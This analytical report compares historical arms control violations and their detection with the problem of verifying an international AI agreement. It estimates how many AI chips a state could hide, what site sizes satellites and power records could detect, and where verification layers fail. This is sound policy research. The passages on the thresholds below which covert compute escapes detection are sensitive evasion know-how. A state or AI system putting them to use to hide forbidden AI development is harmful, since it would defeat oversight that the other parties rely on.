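If the response only restores the balance, *P* is zero, and a state can expect to gain from cheating unless detection and response are both certain. In an invented example with a 90 per cent chance of detection but a 10 per cent chance of a response, the penalty would have to be about ten times the gain to deter cheating. If those chances were 50 and 80 per cent, one and a half times the gain would be enough. Inspections can also make cheating less valuable, for instance by forcing a government to work slowly and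 on a small scale. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) accounts for both this effect and the chance of detection.

The Krasnoyarsk radar fits Iklé's argument best. According to Koch and colleagues, Soviet officials assumed that the United States would soon find the radar but would accept it as a minor technical violation. They built it because *r* in the formula was close to zero, even though *d* was close to one.

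The American response was persistent but not very severe. In May 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified missile treaty, in response to Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles while the radar still stood. The constant demand for the radar's demolition, combined with Gorbachev's wish for better relations, probably succeeded. Koch and colleagues conclude that two-party agreements are generally easier to enforce than those with many parties, but they rely on this one success, which Gorbachev's aims could explain equally well.

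Syria's behaviour also changed with the penalty it could expect. In 2013, under threat of American air strikes, Assad gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By 2021, the case against his government was stronger, since investigators had found that his air force used sarin, but the threat was much weaker. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW that year, and Assad gave up nothing more.

With the Soviet germ weapons, the United States could not even restore the balance because, as Roberts points out, it was not going to rebuild the biological arsenal it had abandoned in 1969. It could have made its accusations more public, but Iklé had warned that evidence must seem authoritative and impartial, and the United States had already damaged its credibility with the unproven "yellow rain" charges. Private American protests brought only denials until the Soviet Union collapsed.

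Iraq shows that a strong response can succeed without being recognized as a success. Fear of attack led Iraq to destroy almost all its banned weapons in 1991, yet ten years later Roberts, like almost everyone at the time, still treated it as a state whose compliance the world had failed to restore. In the formula, *P* deters cheating only if a government can avoid it by complying, and Iraq did not expect compliance to prevent an attack. The type of threat also mattered. Koch and colleagues find that the air strikes of 1998 made Iraq less cooperative, while the threat of invasion in November 2002 made it more cooperative.

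In North Korea the response made matters worse, at least at first, because the government reacted to losing its oil deliveries by making plutonium for bombs. When it showed off its centrifuges in 2010, it had achieved a fait accompli, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes as the aim of hiding a weapons programme. Koch and colleagues instead blame a weak response, because North Korea was defiant when caught and then received new concessions.

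Both criticisms have some force, but neither comes with a penalty that would have been too harsh for North Korea to absorb and carried no risk of war. Sanctions needed many countries to take part, and Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments cared little about North Korea's violations and East Asian governments cared little about Iraq's. China, whose trade mattered most, had opposed sanctions as early as 1994.

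## Do closed states cheat more, or do they only hide it longer?

Closed states committed all six of these violations. They may cheat more than other states, or they may cheat about as often and conceal it better. They may also find that nobody believes them even when they comply. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Biopreparat's long concealment, for instance, shows how well the Soviet Union could keep a secret, but a country can be good at keeping secrets without breaking more treaties than its neighbours.

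### Why closed states might break more promises

In an open state, the legislature controls the money a government would need to break a treaty, a court may enforce the treaty as law, and an opposition party can win votes by exposing the scheme. Brezhnev's generals faced none of these checks. If closed states do conceal breaches better, that alone could also lead them to commit more, because a government that expects to get away with cheating has less to lose.

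Closed states may also sign more treaties that they don't intend to keep. India and Israel, both democracies, built nuclear weapons without breaking the NPT because they never joined it. Iraq joined and then broke the treaty by trying to build a bomb in secret.

### Why the famous cases cannot give a rate

The Soviet, Iraqi, North Korean and Syrian cases are all discovered violations by closed states. Because they include no open states and no closed states that complied, they can't show how often either kind of state cheats. To measure that, researchers would have to count every state that made a comparable promise, including those that kept it.

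Even a complete list of discovered violations would mislead about which kind of state cheats more. Suppose ten of 100 open states cheat, and so do ten of 100 closed ones. If outsiders catch eight of the open cheats but only four of the closed ones, open states will seem to cheat twice as often, though the true rates are equal. But intelligence agencies mostly watch their adversaries. If they paid little attention to open states and caught only two of the ten open cheats, closed states would seem to cheat twice as often.

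*Seeking the bomb* (Narang, 2022) covers a wider set of countries and classifies the strategies of states that sought nuclear weapons or kept the option open. Hedgers develop some of the necessary capabilities but delay the decision to build a weapon. Sprinters openly pursue a weapon as fast as they can, sheltered pursuers rely on a great power's protection, and hiders put secrecy ahead of speed. The hedgers include Japan, West Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, and the hiders include Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran.

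Narang explains this apparent division between open and closed states more by protection than by openness. According to a 2024 NDU Press review of his book, hiding was the only choice for pariah states and for those caught between nuclear superpowers. He classes both North Korea, as closed as any state in the book, and democratic Israel as sheltered pursuers.

Narang found that ten states had tried to build a bomb in secret and that only South Africa, then under apartheid, had succeeded. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, he says most hiders "get caught along the way". That suggests closed states often fail to keep a large secret permanently, though his list might miss programmes that states quietly abandoned. The list also includes secret weapons programmes whether or not they broke a treaty, and South Africa built its bombs before it joined the NPT.

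### Defectors instead of whistleblowers

The argument that closed states hide violations better is stronger than the argument that they cheat more, because it rests on how people who know about a violation behave. In an open state, an official with doubts can go to a newspaper or a legislator and may suffer for it, but usually does not have to flee. A Soviet scientist had no free newspaper to go to and faced severe punishment for talking, so he had to leave the country to reveal what he knew.

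Defection is a poor substitute for whistleblowing. It requires a chance to travel and often means leaving family behind. The defector then talks to a foreign intelligence service, which may doubt him and will probably keep what he says secret, as happened with Pasechnik.

Officials in closed states also hide things from their own leaders. Officials misled Gorbachev about the biological weapons programme, and Saddam Hussein could not be sure that his subordinates had carried out his orders to disarm. This makes violations harder to detect, because even a leader's sincere denial may be wrong, and it also makes compliance harder to prove.

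### The CIA's shellfish toxin

Open states have kept similar secrets on a smaller scale. In February 1970 President Nixon extended his ban on biological weapons to toxins, poisons that living things produce. The CIA had a small stock of toxins at Fort Detrick, the army's biological laboratory. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, later testified that he and a deputy had verbally ordered an end to the programme. Instead, lower-ranking staff moved the toxins to a CIA storeroom.

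Senate hearings in September 1975, printed in the Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976), established that the CIA had stored 8 milligrams of cobra venom and about 11 grams of shellfish toxin. A scientist who had worked on the shellfish toxin estimated that this was a third of all that anyone had ever produced, and enough to kill 55,000 people by injection. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the Fort Detrick work. An inventory drawn up around the time of the move omitted the toxins, so officials in Washington misled their superiors much as officials in Moscow did.

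Keeping the toxins broke the president's order, but it is less clear whether it broke the BWC. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, spoke of five years' defiance of an international commitment, but the convention bound the United States only from March 1975. NTI explains that parties then had nine months to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful use, and the CIA found and reported the toxins within that time. If the toxins had still been in the storeroom in 1976, the United States would have been in clear breach. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the treaty negotiations, told the committee that holding such material in reserve for possible use was not legitimate.

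They came to light because a CIA officer from outside the project mentioned the Fort Detrick work in late April 1975. The new director, William Colby, had repeatedly told his staff to report questionable past activities. The officer could reveal the work without defecting, but it had still stayed secret for five years.

### South Korea's experiments

South Korea hid nuclear work for longer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes how scientists in Seoul dissolved irradiated uranium in 1982 to study how to separate plutonium. In 2000, scientists at a state institute in Daejeon used lasers to enrich uranium. They made only 200 milligrams, while a bomb needs many kilograms, and the enrichment averaged 10.2 per cent uranium-235, with a peak of 77 per cent.

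South Korea breached its safeguards agreement by failing to report the uranium it had used and produced, the plutonium solution or the design of the equipment, and by recording the dissolved fuel as unirradiated waste. In a statement published in November 2004, the IAEA's board called these failures "of serious concern" but noted that the quantities were not significant (IAEA, 2004). The board did not make a finding of non-compliance in the statement or say that South Korea had broken the NPT's ban on making nuclear weapons.

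The laser work may also have broken the two Koreas' 1992 declaration, depending on what counts as an enrichment facility. The same question applies to North Korea's stored centrifuge parts.

Inspectors found suspicious particles at the Seoul site in 1997, but treated the result with caution because the sampling technique was new there. South Korea did not admit the plutonium experiment when inspectors asked about it in 1999. It also refused their requests in December 2002 and April 2003 to visit its laser centre, and maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. It admitted the plutonium work in March 2004, 22 years after the experiment. In August it disclosed the enrichment in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which had come into force for South Korea that February.

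The government said it had learned of the enrichment only in June 2004. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* also reports that the South Korean institute that did the enrichment had not told the science ministry until then. South Korea was a military dictatorship at the time of the 1982 experiment and a democracy with a free press by the time of the one in 2000, but the press uncovered neither. Inspectors' samples and the new protocol did more to expose them than South Korean democracy.

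### A model bomb for defence

Journalists exposed the third of the American and South Korean cases that test whether open states behave better. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret projects on biological weapons, which the agencies described as defensive. In one, the CIA tried to buy a germ bomb that it feared was for sale abroad, failed, and built a model of it instead. Officials said the model lacked a fuse and other parts needed to make it work, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

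The BWC allows defensive work but bans equipment designed to deliver germs "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The White House said the projects were "fully in accordance" with the convention. A model that cannot go off, built to find out what an enemy's weapon might do, is arguably not designed for hostile purposes, but anyone who built one to improve a weapon could make the same claim. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes a wide grey area between permitted and forbidden work, and places "threat assessment" projects like these among the less credibly defensive ones.

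No international body ruled on the matter. According to an online encyclopaedia article, *Project Clear Vision*, the United States left the bomb project out of its yearly exchange of information under the BWC. If that is right, the United States broke a political promise.

Soviet institutes had also passed off weapons work as defence, and no Soviet newspaper could question it. American reporters could question officials, though foreign governments still had to take the answers largely on trust.

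These cases show that officials in open states also break rules and hide it. Like the cases from closed states, they were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate of cheating. None came near the scale of Biopreparat, which fits the view that openness makes large secrets harder to keep than small ones, but three examples cannot establish it.

### Why closed states are doubted when they comply

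Leonard did not expect the toxins to deter other governments from signing agreements with the United States, because they would believe that its leaders had not ordered the evasion. He thought they might demand more than an American assurance of compliance, which had usually been enough in the past. Other governments rarely trust a closed state that much, because it has no independent press or opposition whose silence would reassure them. South Korea's mild treatment is weaker evidence of a double standard, since its experiments were small, it cooperated after confessing, and it was an American ally.

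A closed state could try to earn trust by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why that can be dangerous. In their model, one state may arm secretly and another decides whether to trust it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much about the first state's defences, the second may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating.

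Verifying a deal is harder in a closed state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal needs a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation. If satellites, spies and newspapers already provide 40 per cent in an open state and 10 per cent in a closed one, inspectors have to add 20 points in the open state and 50 in the closed one. Inspectors in the closed state are also more likely to come across things the government wants to hide for other reasons, such as corruption, a weak economy or dissent in the army.

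In Iraq, the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam. Inspectors who searched his palaces for weapons could learn how to get past his bodyguards. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites where inspectors could learn about his security. They conclude that Iraq was protecting the regime and had no weapons to hide.

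That is persuasive for the late 1990s, but less so for the years when Iraq was still concealing its biological programme. They also argue that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse any inspection. This overlooks the Cheater's Dilemma, in which Iraq feared punishment for each new admission.

Open states face the same danger to a lesser degree. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how few military supplies the country had. In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept them itself. The theory explains why governments so seldom agree on inspections, and why a state might resist them even when it isn't cheating. It does not predict which states will cheat.

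### Closed states that gave weapons up

Negotiators agreed on the missile treaty in 1987 after finding less revealing ways to verify it, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without disclosing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union then destroyed its land-based intermediate-range missiles under the watch of inspectors who could count them, while Biopreparat continued its work without inspection. The same closed government was keeping one treaty and breaking another, so its political system alone cannot explain the difference.

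Libya went from cheating to disclosure under a single ruler. Muammar Gaddafi's government had secretly bought centrifuge equipment from A.Q. Khan's network, in breach of its safeguards agreement. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, it announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya two months earlier, so Gaddafi knew they had good evidence against him. Foreign experts then removed the nuclear equipment, which was far more convincing evidence of disarmament than his promise.

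Closed government may even have made this reversal easier, because Gaddafi did not need anyone's vote. It also let him keep some chemical munitions secret. The new authorities declared them after rebels, helped by American and allied air strikes, overthrew him in 2011.

Narang says leaders who hide a nuclear programme often calculate that, if caught, they will lose the programme but not the regime. In 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret, and Assad stayed in power for another 17 years. Gaddafi gave up his programme voluntarily and fell within eight years. The disclosure did not cause the uprising against him, but a closed government deciding whether to confess could easily conclude from the comparison, rightly or wrongly, that hiding a programme is safer.

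## Could a state hide a large AI project?

A covert AI project is one that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement that limits or monitors AI development. No such binding agreement appears to exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for one, all by researchers and campaigners. If governments did sign one, a state could probably hide a thousand advanced chips, but would find it hard to hide a hundred thousand. How much that matters depends on what the state could do with the chips it hid.

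### Chips, power and people

Developing a leading AI system takes an enormous amount of computing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a main technical reason for monitoring computing power, and says that advanced systems are likely to need even more.

Researchers often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 megawatts day and night, and its cooling equipment has to remove the same amount of heat. That power use and heat make it easier to spot than a centrifuge plant.

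The project also needs technicians to run the site and researchers who know how to train large models. Experienced AI researchers are scarce enough that other governments might notice if many of them left their usual jobs. Two of the eight proposals include monitoring where such people work.

Chips are the hardest thing to obtain unnoticed. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the world's most advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex.

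### How many chips would break the rules?

Four of the proposals would ban training any system with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The limit is 10²⁴ in the strictest proposal, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the other two, a thousand times the strictest limit.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a chip running at 40 per cent of that speed performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. At roughly that rate, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would pass the strictest of these limits in about a month, while a site with 100,000 would need more than nine months to pass the loosest. Inspectors enforcing the strictest limit would therefore have to find much smaller sites than those enforcing the loosest.

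### Six layers of checking

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what its owners say it is. They also have to confirm that nobody is using AI chips in undeclared ways, either inside known data centres or at hidden ones. The team proposes six largely independent "layers" of checking, so that one might catch what another missed:

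1. security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do;
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
3. sensors that measure things such as the chips' power use;
4. programmes that encourage whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. the work of each country's intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. But chip features, interception devices and sensors each seem unlikely to rule out hidden sites alone unless inspectors have already accounted for every chip, since a sensor, for example, measures only the chips it is attached to.

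Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies with relatively little preparation, and without knowing where the chips are. However, it is uncertain how well these methods would work. Baker and colleagues note that the success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. In a closed state, those people would also face the dangers that kept Soviet scientists quiet.

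Satellite images and public information are only supplements in this scheme, because the team considers them less robust.

### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's 2025 catalogue of verification measures, one of the eight proposals, includes inspecting chip factories, tracking chips as they leave and registering their locations. The case for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings is that chips come from a handful of factories but could end up in any of millions of buildings. If inspectors track every new chip, a covert project can use only chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would then need to search for hidden sites only once, when a state joins.

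The existing stock is the difficult part. Koopmanschap and Barten work through it with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development:

- The world has about 20.2 million leading AI chips.
- Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them.
- Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not.

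Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

A single state is unlikely to have collected every missing chip in the world, so the largest real cluster is probably well below the bound. But the bound could also be too low, because chips that a company bought openly could later go to a secret project and still be counted among the 15.7 million with a known owner. A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, about three million, though it looked only for large sites.

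UN inspectors used the same kind of subtraction on Iraq's growth media, and it has the same weakness when applied to chips. A missing chip might be in a secret data centre, but it might also be broken, in storage or in use at a small company that nobody has asked about its chips.

### What smuggling shows about the count

American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are a partial test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total capacity. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, less than half the median estimate, so most of the smuggling has probably left no public trace.

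Trade records are better at revealing routes than quantities. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million within about seven months. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the price the universities paid, those shipments would have contained fewer than 450 chips.

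American officials have also hidden location trackers in AI chip shipments, but only in selected ones they were already investigating, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

An agreement would give inspectors advantages that American customs officers lack. China has not agreed to the export restrictions, so it doesn't have to declare the smuggled chips or let anyone look for them. The chips have also gone to many buyers for ordinary commercial and academic work. So although the smuggling figures show that a lot of chips get past export controls, they don't show that China could gather 660,000 chips into one secret project without inspectors noticing.

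### How small a site could outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what outsiders could detect at four sizes. The table gives their estimates for a site that nobody is trying to conceal.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large site with a conspicuous power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for such a small building; mostly detectable |
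| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets; hard to distinguish |
| 100 | About 100 kW | A unit the size of a 12-metre container, with ordinary air conditioning; nothing distinctive |

Satellites can photograph a site or measure its heat without the host government's permission. The evidence that they can detect data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from one analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every data centre in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less.

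Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search, or an intelligence agency's better equipment, might find smaller sites. A program that recognises every large data centre could also raise many false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one. Three per cent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, which is a small share but still a great many buildings.

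Electricity records can narrow the search, because AI chips draw power steadily while most offices and shops use less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 each.

The smallest data centres are hard to find through electricity records because there are too many candidates. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. They estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power that 100 H100-equivalents need, and many ordinary businesses use as much electricity. The records also belong to utilities, which a closed state may own or control.

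Deliberate concealment would make all these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be hard to hide. They say this range is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment.

Inspections and whistleblowers matter most in this range. Five of the eight proposals would protect whistleblowers, and six would allow challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). An inspector inside a building can tell rows of AI chips from a cold store far more easily than a satellite can, but first needs a reason to choose that building, which a technician or supplier could provide. A small site leaves fewer such leads because it employs fewer people and buys less.

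### How much could China hide before a deal?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centres. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In its supporting research, the group estimates how many chips China could divert if it began a year before the deal, assuming that China does this competently and the United States carries out the plan competently. With 80 per cent confidence, the group puts the amount that China could acquire without giving Washington unambiguous evidence at between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. In the scenario, the world has around 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so this range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about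 1.5 million.

The median capacity does not account for the chance that somebody finds the project. In AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one participant thought it more than 70 per cent likely that spies would uncover a covert project. This was a personal guess about a stricter agreement, under which countries would also destroy their chip factories.

Suppose a hidden project has a 70 per cent chance of being discovered, and that discovery would end it. Average hidden capacity then falls from 1.5 million to 450,000, but this average is misleading because other governments would still face a 30 per cent chance of a project with the full 1.5 million.

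In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. This figure is an assumption needed for the story, not a separate estimate.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, says inspectors could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden. This hidden share is slightly above the top of the group's range and about twice its median. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that states could declare. Their figure measures what an honest state could easily declare and doesn't estimate how much a dishonest state would hide.

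| Source | Hidden or smuggled capacity | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About 1 million chips, or 5 per cent of the world's stock | Rough upper bound from production and ownership |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Estimate of chips smuggled to China through 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, supporting research | 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of world capacity; median 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Estimate of what China could divert, before detection |
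| AI Futures Project, scenario | About 500,000 H100-equivalents | Assumption in one branch |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1.5 per cent of existing chips | A blogger's summary |

Most of these figures are within a factor of three of one million, but they don't confirm one another. Koopmanschap and Barten's one million is a share of today's stock of chips, while the AI Futures Project's 1.5 million is a much smaller share of a stock the group expects to grow about tenfold.

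The share matters because the project's case for Plan A depends on keeping any covert effort far behind. In the scenario, about half the world's capacity goes to AI research, so there is one hidden H100-equivalent for every 200 in open use, or 500,000 against roughly 100 million. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the group's calculation, China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage even with 1.5 per cent hidden. That result depends on a model of the speed of AI progress, and such a model is far less certain than a count of chips.

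### Would fewer chips make cheating easier or harder?

Critics in the online discussion asked why governments should build more data centres under Plan A instead of dismantling the factories that make the chips. The AI Futures Project replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage while everyone else had vastly more. If the rest of the world had given up its chips, the same 100,000 might be enough to get ahead.

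The critic who had estimated the chance of discovery disagreed. He thought Plan A was more vulnerable, because a state that secretly built a better AI could then seize some of the large legal data centres and run it there. He also believed that most chips fail after about five years, so a covert project without new supplies would shrink. If he is right, tracking new chip production would gradually weaken even a project that inspectors never found. He gave no evidence for the five-year figure.

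### Scattered chips and better algorithms

A covert project may not need one large building. Koopmanschap and Barten note that newer training methods need less communication between chips, so developers can spread the work over smaller sites. Doing so weakens any detection method that relies on one site's appearance or power use. Counting chips still works, because 10,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the count however many sites hold them. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralised collections of chips among the things inspectors would have to rule out. More sites would also involve more local staff and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

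More efficient algorithms are a harder problem, because they reduce the number of chips a project needs. Suppose the computing needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. An ability that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take 12,500 after three years and about 100 after ten. Within a decade, the site would shrink from one that is difficult to hide to one with no distinctive outward sign. Koopmanschap and Barten's count also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which could become useful for such work.

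One participant in the online discussion argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that limits on giant data centres would then fail. He wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research. Plan A would instead make research ideas public, which the AI Futures Project thinks would discourage companies from investing in new algorithms. The organisation also wants regulators to slow work on algorithms directly, so that progress comes mainly from adding chips, which are harder for a covert project to obtain than published ideas.

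Published research would still help anyone working in secret. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines researchers discovering how AI systems can keep learning after their release, and calls this "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Another participant in the discussion thought that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power, which would limit how much a small project could gain. Nobody in the discussion could show who was right, and the answer largely determines how long an agreement based on chips would remain enforceable.

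### Tools that do not exist yet

Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies they describe. Until engineers make substantial progress, states could probably get around the chip features and attached devices. Rodriguez and Cox report modest costs of single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware and perhaps an extra 0.1 to 1 per cent for each new data centre. Testing the equipment until rival governments both trust it may take longer than developing it.

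Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario moves too fast. It goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, although the AI Futures Project itself assesses that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. This is a strong objection to the timetable but a weaker one to verification in general, because inspections, interviews and whistleblowing could begin before the devices are ready.

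Friedman objects more broadly that monitoring cannot explain why two rivals would sign such a deal or keep it as their relative power changes. The AI Futures Project shares some of this doubt. Its individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and in the project's analysis the agreement would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

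What an agreement covers also affects how easily others can check compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would face severe political difficulties. Large data centres are easier to check in one respect, because they stay in one place.

### The first declaration

Plan A's supporters call its verification "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies that the parties would still have to trust several things, including each other's first declarations of how many chips they have. The need to trust those declarations is the most serious practical objection, because even perfect tracking of new chips will miss any old ones a state didn't declare.

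Other governments could compare a declaration with their own estimates, but their estimates for China, the country that matters most to Washington, are poor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* urges the United States to monitor cloud computing companies, for instance by making them identify their customers, because its own estimate is so uncertain. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, thirteen times the capacity of a site with 100,000. An honest Chinese declaration could therefore fall far below an American estimate and look like cheating, while a false one could match the estimate and still leave out enough chips for a large project.

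## Which lessons of these cases apply to AI agreements?

Like the inspectors in these cases, inspectors of an AI agreement would argue about what large buildings were for, look for forbidden work behind a lawful front and try to account for missing supplies. But the comparison is limited, because a trained AI system is software that people can copy, and AI has an enormous number of lawful uses.

### Where the comparisons fail

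A large data centre resembles the Krasnoyarsk radar in that satellites can find it and the dispute would be about its purpose. Analysts inferred the radar's purpose from its position and the tilt of its antennas, which the Soviet Union couldn't change without rebuilding it. The outside of a data centre reveals much less. The same chips can train a new AI system or run an existing one for customers, and the operator can switch between the two by loading different software.

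Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that training an AI system with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow cables to hinder training, but they would have to enter the building to check them, and new training methods might get round the restriction.

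Forbidden training inside a declared data centre resembles the weapons work at Biopreparat, which also made real medicines. Inspectors of a data centre would have one advantage, because chips can log their work, while a fermenter keeps no record of what grew in it last month. Inspectors could also rerun a declared job to see whether the results match.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also wrote a draft treaty that avoids the BWC's difficulty of judging purpose. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Whatever the developer intended, any unauthorised work beyond these limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A numerical limit is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on intent. But Baker and colleagues point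 out that proving a developer obeyed a technical rule doesn't show that the rule prevents the harm.

Existing AI systems could do forbidden research while appearing to serve ordinary customers. Scher and colleagues think this would be much harder to detect than new training, and might become impossible to detect as the systems improve.

Unaccounted-for AI chips resemble Iraq's missing bacterial growth media. Iraq's imports of the media exposed its biological weapons program because its hospitals could never have used so much. Lawful demand for AI chips has no such obvious limit, so a large purchase is not suspicious in itself. Chips can also be reused for one job after another, whereas Iraq used up its growth media.

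Finding the chips might not end the violation, because copies of any system trained on them could be stored anywhere. A state that had deleted every copy of a forbidden system could not prove it, so even a full confession could lead to a false alarm like the one over Iraq.

The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium plants but dealt with uranium enrichment only indirectly, through an earlier promise. An AI agreement that limited only chips would leave a similar gap, because better algorithms can make up for fewer chips. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would greatly reduce the computing needed for AI. This may be the draft's hardest rule to verify. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

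### How long is too long?

Suppose that outsiders have a constant 50 per cent chance each year of detecting a hidden project. The chance that it is still hidden after *t* years is 0.5 to the power *t*, which is about 71 per cent after six months. The table gives the results for other detection rates. All these rates are invented.

| Yearly chance of detection | Still hidden after 6 months | After 2 years | After 5 years |
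|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 64% | 33% |
| 50% | 71% | 25% | 3% |
| 75% | 50% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 10% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

If outsiders had a 50 per cent chance each year of exposing a covert programme, they would almost certainly expose one that needed ten years. To have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a programme within six months, they would need a yearly chance of 99 per cent.

The real chance of detection would vary over time. A new project has made few purchases and hired few people, so it leaves fewer leads. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* also observes that detection methods have tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, as they did after the discoveries in Iraq.

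Iraq hid its enrichment work for about nine years and still had no bomb, because separating uranium is slow. AI development leaves much less time to detect a violation. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A hidden project would have far fewer chips than an open one, so it would probably take longer, but the leading country could still tolerate little delay.

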